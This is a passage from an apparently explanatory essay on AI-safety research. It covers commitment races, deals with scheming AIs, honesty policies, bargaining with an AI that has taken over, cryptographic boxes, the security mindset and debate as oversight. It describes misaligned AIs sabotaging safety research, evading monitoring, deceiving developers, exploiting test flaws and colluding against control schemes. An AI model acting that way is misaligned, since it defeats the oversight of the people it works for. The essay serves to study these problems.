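In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI-safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AIs might compete in this way with much more at stake. He described agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

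Alice's position depends on whether she commits before working out what Bob has committed to, not on which of them commits first in time. If she works out his commitment first, she is in the position of the driver in a game of Chicken who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. This gives her a reason to commit before she has learned or thought much. Kokotajlo argues that adopting updateless decision theory can have the same effect as committing early, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

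In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war. Both solutions are well-known definitions of a reasonable compromise, but they can give different answers. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide 100 units, Bob has no use for more than 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob, so she gets about 67 and he gets about 33. If Alice insists on 67 and Bob insists on 50, each will see the other's demand as bullying.

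Kokotajlo argues that an AI might make its commitments early, before it is wise enough to foresee the danger of a commitment race. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but they also can't bind themselves for life on a whim, as an AI might by changing its code. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, though a year later he called them one of the most important things to think about.

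*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. If both AIs commit without looking at each other, they can make incompatible commitments, like two drivers in a game of chicken who crash because neither looked. The author kept the narrower claim that two sides can avoid disaster if their demands overlap only slightly.

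A rule that Yudkowsky suggested on LessWrong in 2013 has a similar aim. If Bob thinks 50 is fair and Alice demands 67, he accepts with 74% probability. Alice then averages just under 50, so she gains nothing by demanding more than Bob considers fair, but they still usually reach a deal. The rule deters Alice only if she knows about it before she commits to her demand.

### Revealing a secret only to those who have promised

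Even players who can make any conditional promise may fight if one of them has a secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army, and the second accepts the offer or goes to war.

Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the second country has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. It can expect 60 from a war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak. The first country thinks the army has a one in four chance of being strong. If it offers 60, the second country always accepts, and the first keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the army is weak and fights a war worth 20 to it when the army is strong, for an average of 65. So it offers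 20, and there is war whenever the army is strong, although both countries would have preferred a split of 70 for the second country and 30 for the first to that war.

The strong country could invite inspectors. In many games, being able to prove one's strength is enough to prevent this kind of conflict, because anyone who refuses looks weak. But here the strong country may prefer war to an inspection, because the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that the first country could attack.

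DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that reads the other player's device before deciding what to disclose and what to do. The second country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device commits the first country to offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone. If the first country submits any other device, that country learns nothing and the second country punishes it.

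DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that devices like these can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them and revealed nothing. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The devices can therefore prevent wars and failed sales that happen because each side hides its strength or the price it would accept. Earlier theorems covered only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop that condition because they assume that players can verify whatever the others disclose.

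In the simplest version, the devices recognise one another by identity, which makes them as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton built a more flexible version from programs that simulate each other, in which a player can gain only a tiny amount by cheating. They describe the scheme as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve, since current systems can't make or check such commitments.

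If the army's strength and its weak point were both facts about data, a zero-knowledge proof could establish the strength without revealing the weak point, and the country wouldn't need a promise. But inspectors who walk around a military base will see both. The theorem also doesn't select one efficient outcome. Splits of 65-35 and 75-25 would both prevent the war, so the countries could still race to commit to the split they prefer.

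### Making a clash less costly

Oesterheld told AXRP (2023), Filan's podcast about AI risk, that conflicts like the Cuban missile crisis could happen again with AI making some of the decisions. He and Vincent Conitzer have studied how to make such conflicts less harmful without settling who should win. In their method, called a safe Pareto improvement, the players change the instructions they give their representatives so that no player ends up worse off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

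Suppose Alice and Bob send AI agents to play Chicken for them, where a crash stands for a war in which each owner loses 10 points. The owners agree beforehand to replace the war with a trade dispute in which each loses 2, but they tell their agents to treat the dispute as if it were as bad as the war. The agents face the same choice as before, so they should play the same way. If they would have clashed 10% of the time, each owner gains 0.8 points on average, and if they would never have clashed, nobody loses anything. Neither owner has to predict how the agents will bargain.

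The agreement fails if Bob secretly tells his agent that the penalty for a clash is only 2. His agent will then take more risks and may win more often. Alice needs a way to check what goals Bob's agent was built to pursue, which is the same problem that secure joint construction and remote attestation are meant to solve.

### Deals with an AI that may be hiding its goals

DiGiovanni and Clifton cite the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars partly by secrets and by the difficulty of making binding promises. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, applies his analysis to bargains between people and AIs in *Making deals with early schemers*. The paper considers an AI that secretly works against its developer but has at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI expects more capable systems to replace it, and they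 may not share its goals. Both the AI and the developer would lose if one of these systems took over, so both could gain from a deal.

Under the proposed deal, the developer donates money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI stops sabotaging safety research, reports security flaws it knows about, or demonstrates how it could evade monitoring. The foundation keeps most of the money in escrow until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its word. The AI and the foundation's trustees then decide how to spend it, as long as they do no harm. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a similar exchange, in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people compensate them later. Nardo credits the core of the scheme to the law professor Gabriel Weil.

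Experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would look like and whether the idea is worth considering, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* One difficulty is that an AI's doubts about being paid raise the price. If an AI would accept $1 million in cash but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the developer will pay, the developer must promise $10 million. Redwood warns that an implausibly generous offer may make the AI more suspicious. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the higher price can use up everything the two sides stood to gain.

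What the developer is buying also matters. The taxonomy rates the prospects highest for buying evidence of misalignment that people can check immediately. It rates them lower for buying a promise not to attempt a takeover, which people may only be able to check much later. Even an AI that wants to confess may have no evidence that would convince a sceptic, so a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for a confession and more for compelling proof.

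### One side can read, copy and rewrite the other

In a program game, both players can read each other's code. A developer can inspect an AI's weights and often its written reasoning, but the AI can't inspect the developer. By default, the AI forgets the negotiation when it ends, while the developer keeps the record and can try again with different wording. If the developer makes a bad offer to 500 copies and each has a 1% chance of accepting, there is a 99% chance that at least one accepts. The developer could also retrain the AI until it agrees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) concludes that there should be some limits on such methods but doesn't settle exactly what they should be.

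An AI could expose itself just by asking what it would get for confessing, because the question suggests that it has something to confess. The taxonomy proposes telling AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, even if they are not, so that the developer learns nothing from the negotiation unless the AI accepts a deal. Zero-knowledge proofs protect a secret in a similar way.

The AI also has to work out whether the offer is real. Developers routinely test AIs in invented situations, and no law protects an AI from fraud. A digital signature looks like a natural solution. The developer would publish a key, and the AI would learn it in training and trust only offers signed with the matching private key.

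Lukas Finnveden considers this idea in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, but he knows of no way for a language model to check a signature in a single pass through its network. The model would probably need a separate program, and the developer controls what that program reports. Forethought points out the same weakness in asking a model to check a hash. Even if the AI could check the signature, that would show only that the developer wrote the offer, and the AI also needs to know whether the developer intends to keep it.

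Finnveden proposes an "honesty string" instead, a fixed piece of text that the company uses only when it is telling the truth. Forethought's draft develops this into a policy for an imaginary company. The company marks certain statements with a pair of tags and promises not to lie between them. It makes exceptions for pretraining data and for some safety tests on models trained not to rely on the tags. It filters the tags out of users' messages and logs every authorised use. A compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter, and the policy protects employees who expose violations against retaliation. The AI's training data include internal discussions of the policy, so that it can learn whether staff follow it. The company also keeps the weights of every model it deploys, so that it can later compensate any it harmed by deceiving them.

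This policy gives the AI better evidence but still relies on people to provide it honestly. According to the taxonomy, the prospects are better for AIs that do machine-learning research inside a company. To be useful, these AIs need accurate beliefs about the field, including how well people can deceive AIs, so they could judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would cost more than honouring it. At present, though, training on tens of thousands of invented documents can give a model plausible false beliefs, and the taxonomy concludes that current AIs have no information channel that is secure against their developers.

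### Would an AI that had taken over keep a bargain?

Redwood's deals are for AIs that people can still control. Some people hope that even an AI that had taken over would treat humans well, because agents that follow updateless decision theory or something like it can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this misunderstands the theory. Such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, which normally requires the other side's choice to depend on its own. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator for the same reason.

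Suppose people release an AI because they guess there is an even chance it will leave them half the universe. If they can't tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one, they would release either kind, so the AI loses nothing by keeping everything. To make a real bargain, they would have to understand its mind well enough to see whether it will keep its promise. Soares thinks people with that understanding could probably build an AI with good goals and would not need the bargain.

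In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) agrees that many proposed bargains fail, but defends one. If people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, they could use it to simulate many worlds like ours in which an AI takes over, and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares the people in its world. An AI that takes over in the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

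Let *q* be the probability that the AI's world is a simulation. By sparing people, the AI loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is a simulation. If the AI values every planet equally, it should spare people when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Soares had already objected to a similar proposal, writing that humanity's chance of success might be so small that the AI could ignore it, and that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi considers the chance large enough to matter and says he would contribute from his own share, but nobody could hold him or anyone else to that promise. His plan also relies on the kind of early, poorly informed commitment that Kokotajlo fears, because the AI must rewrite itself to protect people before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

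### What escrow leaves to institutions

A signature can show who wrote an offer and whether anyone has altered it, if the AI can reliably check it. Escrow reduces the risk that the developer will keep the money once the AI has helped. Neither can establish whether the AI kept its side of the deal. A smart contract could release the money automatically, but it would still need an oracle to report whether the AI had sabotaged any research.

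In Redwood's plan, the trustees must represent the AI's interests, but the AI can't sue them if they fail. It is not a legal person, so it can't own property or enforce a contract. Redwood wants to bind the trustees legally as far as possible, but expects this to be hard because the law was not designed for it. Redwood would therefore also choose trustees who care about the task.

Even an AI that has been paid in full should doubt what the payment is worth. In the taxonomy's example, a developer opens a bank account for an AI, puts money in it and hands over the password, but people may be less willing to defend an AI's property than another person's. The taxonomy therefore favours payments that the AI can verify and use quickly and that nobody can take back. These may satisfy an AI that wants something now, but an AI with plans for the distant future needs property rights that later governments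 will respect.

A company also has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future resources, though it can offer money or computing time. One reader of the taxonomy objected that technology companies have no right to negotiate for their country or for humanity, and that a government that took AI risk seriously would strongly disapprove of private talks with an AI known to be misaligned. The taxonomy's author agreed that companies lack this authority and would be happy to see governments negotiate instead.

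## Can security take the place of good goals?

A developer needs to bargain with an AI only if the AI wants something that the developer doesn't. Most alignment researchers hope to avoid bargaining by giving AIs good goals. Nick Szabo thought they were working on the wrong problem, because he believed an AI's goals wouldn't matter if computers were secure enough.

### Szabo and Dai disagree

In a 2012 LessWrong post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai quoted Szabo's view and explained why he no longer believed something similar. "Friendliness" was Yudkowsky's term for having goals that are good for people. Szabo had dismissed talk of AI goals as hopelessly vague and had written that people could usefully ask only about computer security, especially the security of property rights. He reasoned from ciphers. If one-way functions exist, people can build ciphers that no attacker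 can break in a practical amount of time, whatever the attacker's intelligence or goals. If computers could resist malicious software equally well, nobody would need to ask about the software's goals either.

Dai thought that attackers have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the user. An operating system has no such protection, because an attacker may need only one mistake among millions of lines of code. Szabo had cited a 2004 report on virus-safe computing for Windows XP, but eight years later malware still infected the latest systems easily. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which exist to provide security, had contained flaws that attackers could use.

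This objection may weaken as AI makes it easier to prove that software meets a specification. But someone still has to write the specification, and Dai also doubted that anyone could write one for security in general.

Dai imagined living in an impregnable fortress while an AI outside sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. It persuades him to give up his own goals and adopt the AI's. Nobody has broken into the fortress, but it is hard to say that his property rights are intact. The AI might do the same to his robot servant, which would then work for the AI while believing that it still worked for him. Dai saw no way to define "subverted", for a person or a machine, without referring to its goals. He concluded that solving security in full is not very different from solving friendliness.

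Szabo replied that the two most important things to study were security and law. He did not think a philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, which millions of intelligent people had developed over more than a thousand years and tested daily on real agents with different values. He also suggested a more precise substitute for goals, the postcondition, which is a statement that must be true when a program finishes. A sorting program's postcondition is that its output contains the same items as its input, in sorted order. Other software could ignore the output of any program that violated its postconditions.

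A lawyer objected that police officers, not abstract rules, apply the force behind the law, and that legislators can change almost any rule a judge announces. Another commenter pointed out that the weak are easier to restrain than the strong. This commenter therefore thought civilian control of the armed forces was a better comparison than ordinary law, and credited its success more to ideology and technology than to legal rules.

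Dai also rejected the charge of vagueness. Cryptographers have several competing definitions of "secure", and some schemes that satisfy a formal definition still let attackers steal information in ways the designer did not foresee. Hundreds of researchers had worked on those definitions for decades, while the study of AI goals had barely begun. He asked why Szabo's criticism did not apply equally to the cryptography of 1980.

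Szabo's approach works best for rules a computer can check, like "only Alice's key can move Alice's money". It is much harder to write down a rule that nobody may manipulate Alice into giving her money away, and even a perfectly secure ledger would record that transfer as valid.

### Many AIs under common rules

In 2017, Peterson and colleagues argued more fully for a position close to Szabo's. They objected that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made safety depend on unsolved moral philosophy. To give a dominant AI the right goal, its designers would first have to work out what people want or ought to want, and they might not finish before someone built the AI. Peterson and colleagues compared this to the old search for a perfect ruler. Following Karl Popper, they held that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there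 had to be a single ruler.

Institutions let people cooperate without agreeing on ultimate goals. People normally make a voluntary exchange only if everyone involved expects to gain, so a civilisation built on such exchanges tends, imperfectly, to develop in ways that benefit its members. It has also survived contact with corporations and states, which are far more capable than any individual. Peterson and colleagues argued that if designers could control the first advanced AI well enough to choose its goal, they should instead use that control to spread the technology among many parties.

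That argument is conditional. Designers who can't control an AI's behaviour can't make it accept a place among equals either. The AIs might also cooperate against people. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, calls this an enormous problem for any plan that relies on setting AIs against each other. It cites the proofs that programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It warns that people who design such plans tend to imagine the AIs giving up instead of looking for a way to defeat the plan.

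Secure property rights also help only people who own something. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged the growing concern that human skills would lose most of their economic value once AIs surpassed people at everything. They suggested gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people could live on capital instead of wages. But someone would have to decide how to divide these resources, and protecting existing property doesn't determine how to do that.

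Peterson and colleagues were pessimistic about how soon the world would adopt secure software. A small company gains little by building it, because attackers prefer larger targets, and once the company has grown, its insecure code is expensive to replace. After a major attack, frightened organisations would probably spend more on the methods that had just failed, because those methods count as best practice. Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure systems would grow alongside the old ones and eventually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes.

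Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, reached a related conclusion in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He thinks humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Likewise, people could contain the damage from hostile AIs if defenders had more computing power and equally capable AIs. Barak's defence can therefore tolerate some AIs that misbehave, but it still requires most of the powerful ones to do what their specifications say.

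### Running an AI under encryption

Paul Christiano's 2010 proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, would secure the untrusted AI instead of the world around it. He imagined an AI called Hal that was smart enough to design a friendly AI but might itself be hostile. He also assumed researchers had an automatic test that accepts an AI only if the test can verify that the AI is friendly.

1. The researchers encrypt Hal and run it under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to carry out a program without decrypting it. Hal's output is encrypted too.
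2. After a while they delete Hal and apply the test to its output, still under encryption. They decrypt only the result, a single bit that means pass or fail.
3. If the output fails, they do nothing more. If it passes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only what it produces.

Christiano argues by contradiction that this arrangement is safe. If running Hal had an effect that an efficient observer without the secret key could detect, the observer could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, Hal's computation has no detectable effect on the rest of the world until someone uses the key. This guarantee depends on the assumption that a problem in the geometry of lattices is computationally hard, and on the researchers keeping the key away from the computation. It does not cover what happens after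 they decrypt something.

The same method could work for any problem whose answer a computer can check. If only one answer is correct, Hal can either supply it or fail. If 1,024 answers would pass, Hal can influence the researchers by choosing among them, and its choice carries ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

### Who writes the test?

Yudkowsky objected to the test because he thought it very unlikely that people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed was friendly, but not build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of trustworthy programmers while their AI improved itself. People would need much stronger methods to check a finished mind from an enemy. Another reader compared the scheme to making space suits for horses, which nobody did because engineers who could reach the Moon could also build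 an electric rover.

Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. If he and Yudkowsky were both right, he added, "then we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much Hal could help. Hal could find the proof that the new AI was friendly and a simple program could check it, so people would only need a formal language in which to state what friendliness means. Christiano conceded that devising one might be as hard as the original problem. In another comment, he said the weak point of the scheme was the test, not the encryption.

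This is Dai's objection to Szabo in another form. Cryptography can keep the output sealed, but deciding when to unseal it requires a definition of good goals. The definition must also be extremely reliable. If the test rejects a friendly AI, the researchers have wasted a run, but if it accepts a hostile one, they may not get another chance, and Hal may be searching for that mistake. Christiano's method looks more promising for narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a short program that predicts some physical data.

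### The price of encryption

Christiano knew that homomorphic encryption was very inefficient and expected it to improve over the following decades. Later estimates still put the computation it requires at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the ordinary amount. An hour's work would take an AI six weeks at the lower figure and 114 years at the higher. On optimistic assumptions, specialised chips might eventually reduce the factor to between 10 and 100, but a company that paid even ten times as much as its competitors for computing would struggle to keep up.

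Encryption also gives great power to whoever holds the key and chooses the test, since they decide whether anyone can use a very capable AI and for what. They are a trusted third party of the kind Szabo warned about. Several institutions could each hold part of the key so that none could use it alone, but they would then have to coordinate every decryption.

Lysandre Terrisse has looked for a cryptographic box that needs no hardness assumption. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) proposed using a quantum form of homomorphic encryption, but Terrisse later found that the chosen protocol leaks information about the program. In July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* turned to secure multi-party computation instead. Two groups, one including Shafi Goldwasser and the other including David Chaum, had discovered suitable protocols in the 1980s.

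The salary example earlier used random numbers that add up to a secret, which is enough for computing sums. Chaum's group used random lines, which also allow multiplication. To share the secret number 5, someone picks a random line that equals 5 at *x* = 0, such as 5 + 3*x*, and gives Alice, Bob and Charlie each a different point on it. Any two of them can work out the line and so the secret. In the finite number systems that real protocols use, one point alone reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

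| | Alice (*x* = 1) | Bob (*x* = 2) | Charlie (*x* = 3) | Hidden value (*x* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret, 5 + 3*x* | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Second secret, 2 + 4*x* | 6 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Each adds their two numbers | 14 | 21 | 28 | 7 |
| Each multiplies their two numbers | 48 | 110 | 196 | 10 |

The sums lie on a new line that hides 5 + 2, and the products lie on a parabola that hides 5 × 2. The three parties exchange more random numbers to turn the parabola back into a line before they continue. Since the parties can add and multiply, they can run any program without knowing what it is.

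Terrisse demonstrated the protocol on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules and can in principle carry out any computation. A large pattern took about one second per step, only three times as long as without the protocol. But the demonstration kept all three parties' shares on one computer. Separate computers would have to exchange messages at each round of multiplication. If each exchange took 0.05 seconds, about the time Terrisse gives for a signal to travel between opposite sides of the Earth, a program with a million successive rounds would spend 14 hours waiting. Preparing the random numbers in advance and adding more parties would reduce the number of exchanges.

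The protocol replaces a hardness assumption with trust in people. All three parties must follow the rules, and any two of them could pool their points and read the program. The design needs at least three parties because two could not run arbitrary programs this way. The protocol also does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the researchers still need a test to decide what they can safely read.

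### The security mindset

Yudkowsky borrowed a way of thinking from security, not a mechanism. Bruce Schneier describes it in *The Security Mindset*, where he argues that engineers normally think about how to make something work, while security professionals think about how to make it fail. His example is a toy ant farm he opened with a friend, which came with a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that a company would post live insects, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send them to any address he wrote on the card.

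They also worry about failures that look harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, discusses companies that sent e-mails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would vanish. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the companies' misdirected mail, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

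MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia about attacks. A programmer with ordinary paranoia protects the file of users' passwords in case someone tries to steal it, while one with the security mindset stores only hashes of the passwords, so that the system depends less on keeping the file secret. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert called Coral warns that nobody can add this kind of robustness to a finished product. She estimates that a secure version of a new system takes at least 50% longer to build, or two years longer, whichever is less.

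Yudkowsky borrows explicitly from Schneier, opening his Arbital page with a quotation from him. He acknowledges that the comparison is inexact, because an AI that turns out as intended is not an adversary. But he argues that an AI may find loopholes in its goal, so its designer has to search for them the way a codebreaker searches for flaws in a cipher.

One of its examples depends on encryption. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI whose goal was to get better at compressing what it observes would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. But such an AI could do much better by building a device that shows it an encrypted stream of zeros and then reveals the key. The stream looks random and can't be compressed until the AI has the key, which lets it compress the stream to almost nothing. The AI can repeat this forever.

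Arbital also recommends simple, mathematical designs, because complicated ones can hide weaknesses. Germany's Enigma machine passed each letter through a series of rotating wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through them. This made the cipher more complicated but easier to break, because it meant no letter could be encrypted as itself.

Yudkowsky thinks AI designers are in the same position as cryptographers. Engineers building a bridge need to find one design that stands up, but cryptographers need a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of, and surviving all the attacks so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

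### Is a trained model like a cipher?

Cryptographers can define failure precisely. For example, an encryption scheme fails if an efficient attacker without the key can tell the encryptions of two messages apart noticeably better than by guessing. Such definitions sometimes miss real attacks, as Dai pointed out, but researchers can try to prove or refute that a scheme meets them. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a model with bad values. Barak wants developers to write detailed specifications and train AIs to follow them. Where a specification is unclear, he wants an AI to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, which is a sensible standard but not one that a proof checker can apply.

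A cipher also faces outside attackers, but Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the training of a model usually doesn't. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it, and soon almost all their attacks succeed. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat a technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time, so Pope considers such a technique close to a full solution.

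Pope accepts that deployed models have real attackers, since some users write prompts designed to make them misbehave. But he argues that a model can have good values without withstanding every possible input. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make any person act badly, and we don't conclude that everyone is bad. Pope instead asks whether a person or an AI tries to avoid situations that would corrupt it. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children.

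A commenter on Arbital noted that advice to adopt the security mindset usually implies that attacks would cost more than the extra work of preventing them, but thought the balance was quite different for AI than for ordinary security. Some approaches to controlling AI already have problems that would probably rule them out, such as making systems 100 times as expensive. By that standard, homomorphic encryption is too expensive even if it has no subtle flaws.

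### When optimisation acts like an attacker

A search can find the flaws in a test even if, as Pope rightly says, the training process has no wish to defeat its designers. Suppose a test wrongly accepts one bad program in a million. It will almost certainly catch a single bad program chosen at random, but a search that tries ten million bad programs and keeps whatever passes will end up with about ten. Training is also a search for whatever scores well, so the more powerful it is, the more a designer has to worry about rare mistakes in the scoring. How often training finds bad programs depends on which kinds of program it tends to produce, and Pope expects training on human writing to favour models that resemble people.

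The resulting model may also search for weaknesses itself. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) compares AI development to building bridges that, if slightly wrong, look for their own weak points and hide them from the engineers. In such a field, seeing more of the system doesn't necessarily make it safer. If prison guards start watching office block 17, the prisoners may do useful work there and dig their tunnel in block 18. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he doesn't think this makes present research adversarial, because that research aims to avoid creating such an AI.

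A reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* lists ways people might avoid ever facing a hostile optimiser much stronger than themselves. They could agree not to build one, or AIs might turn out not to pursue explicit goals. People's abilities might grow alongside those of their AIs, or each generation of aligned AIs could help design a slightly more capable one. A detector for hostile AIs would then need a very low failure rate, but it wouldn't have to withstand an opponent determined to fool it. The reply assumes that AI improves gradually, and its author would be much less optimistic about a sudden jump. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that people don't need to build AIs with long-term goals that would remain safe however hard the AIs pursued them.

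Even without an attacker, a 99% success rate may not be enough. If developers train 100 models and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, where one AI quickly outgrows all the others, a single bad model could be fatal. In Barak's scenario, the 99 or so good models could keep the bad one in check. But if all developers use the same technique and it has a hidden flaw, their models may fail together, and the defenders would be relying on AIs with the same flaw as the attacker.

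## Can a weak judge check a stronger AI?

Somebody has to judge what AIs produce, whether developers rely on good goals or on AIs that keep one another in check. This gets harder as AIs write programs and contracts that are too long for anyone to read closely. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. One of their best-known proposals comes from interactive proofs, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

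### What a limited verifier can check

In 1992 Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, published a proof that IP = PSPACE, which shows how much a verifier can check by such questioning. IP is the class of problems whose answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different states, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion states a second. Because the two classes are the same, a verifier can check the result of a calculation that it could never repeat.

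The verifier does this by turning the claim into a series of claims about polynomials and testing them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2. If a prover passes one off as the other, a verifier that picks *x* at random from 1 to 1,000 will catch the lie 99.8% of the time.

A verifier can check more with two provers than with one. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that two provers let a polynomial-time verifier check any calculation that takes exponentially long, even if it also needs exponential memory. The provers must not communicate, like suspects questioned separately, which makes it hard for them to lie consistently.

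These theorems apply only to problems with a precise mathematical definition. To find out whether a contract is fair, a developer has to ask people, and human judgement is a black box that a verifier can question but can't turn into a polynomial. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE is false once a calculation can consult a black box, but show that a limited verifier can still succeed if two provers compete.

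### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, had suggested such a competition five years earlier, as a game between two AIs. Christiano had previously proposed running an untrusted AI under encryption.

1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
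4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the developers train both AIs to win.

Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can assess each point once Alice or Bob raises it.

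Irving and colleagues compared debate to a hierarchy of problem classes. NP corresponds to questions where people can recognise a good answer, so a single AI can learn to find one. Other answers have flaws that people notice only when a second AI points them out, and that criticism may also be flawed, so each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. With perfect debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

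PSPACE is also the class in Shamir's theorem, but the proof for debate is simpler and needs no algebra. A debate is a game with alternating moves, like Go, and deciding who wins such a game is in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited. The result therefore also holds when the judge is a black box. The paper borrows explicitly from academic complexity theory, not from the cypherpunks, and states its main result as a theorem about complexity classes.

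The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is always right about simple statements. Irving and colleagues therefore called it an analogy. In practice, the proposal depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left for experiments to test.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A debate can settle a question that the judge could never work out alone. In one of the 2018 examples, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some huge limit. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

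In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Part Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up in each row and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate over the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

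*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge has to read. In its version of debate, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If the calculation has a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more: Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it.

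### The image experiment

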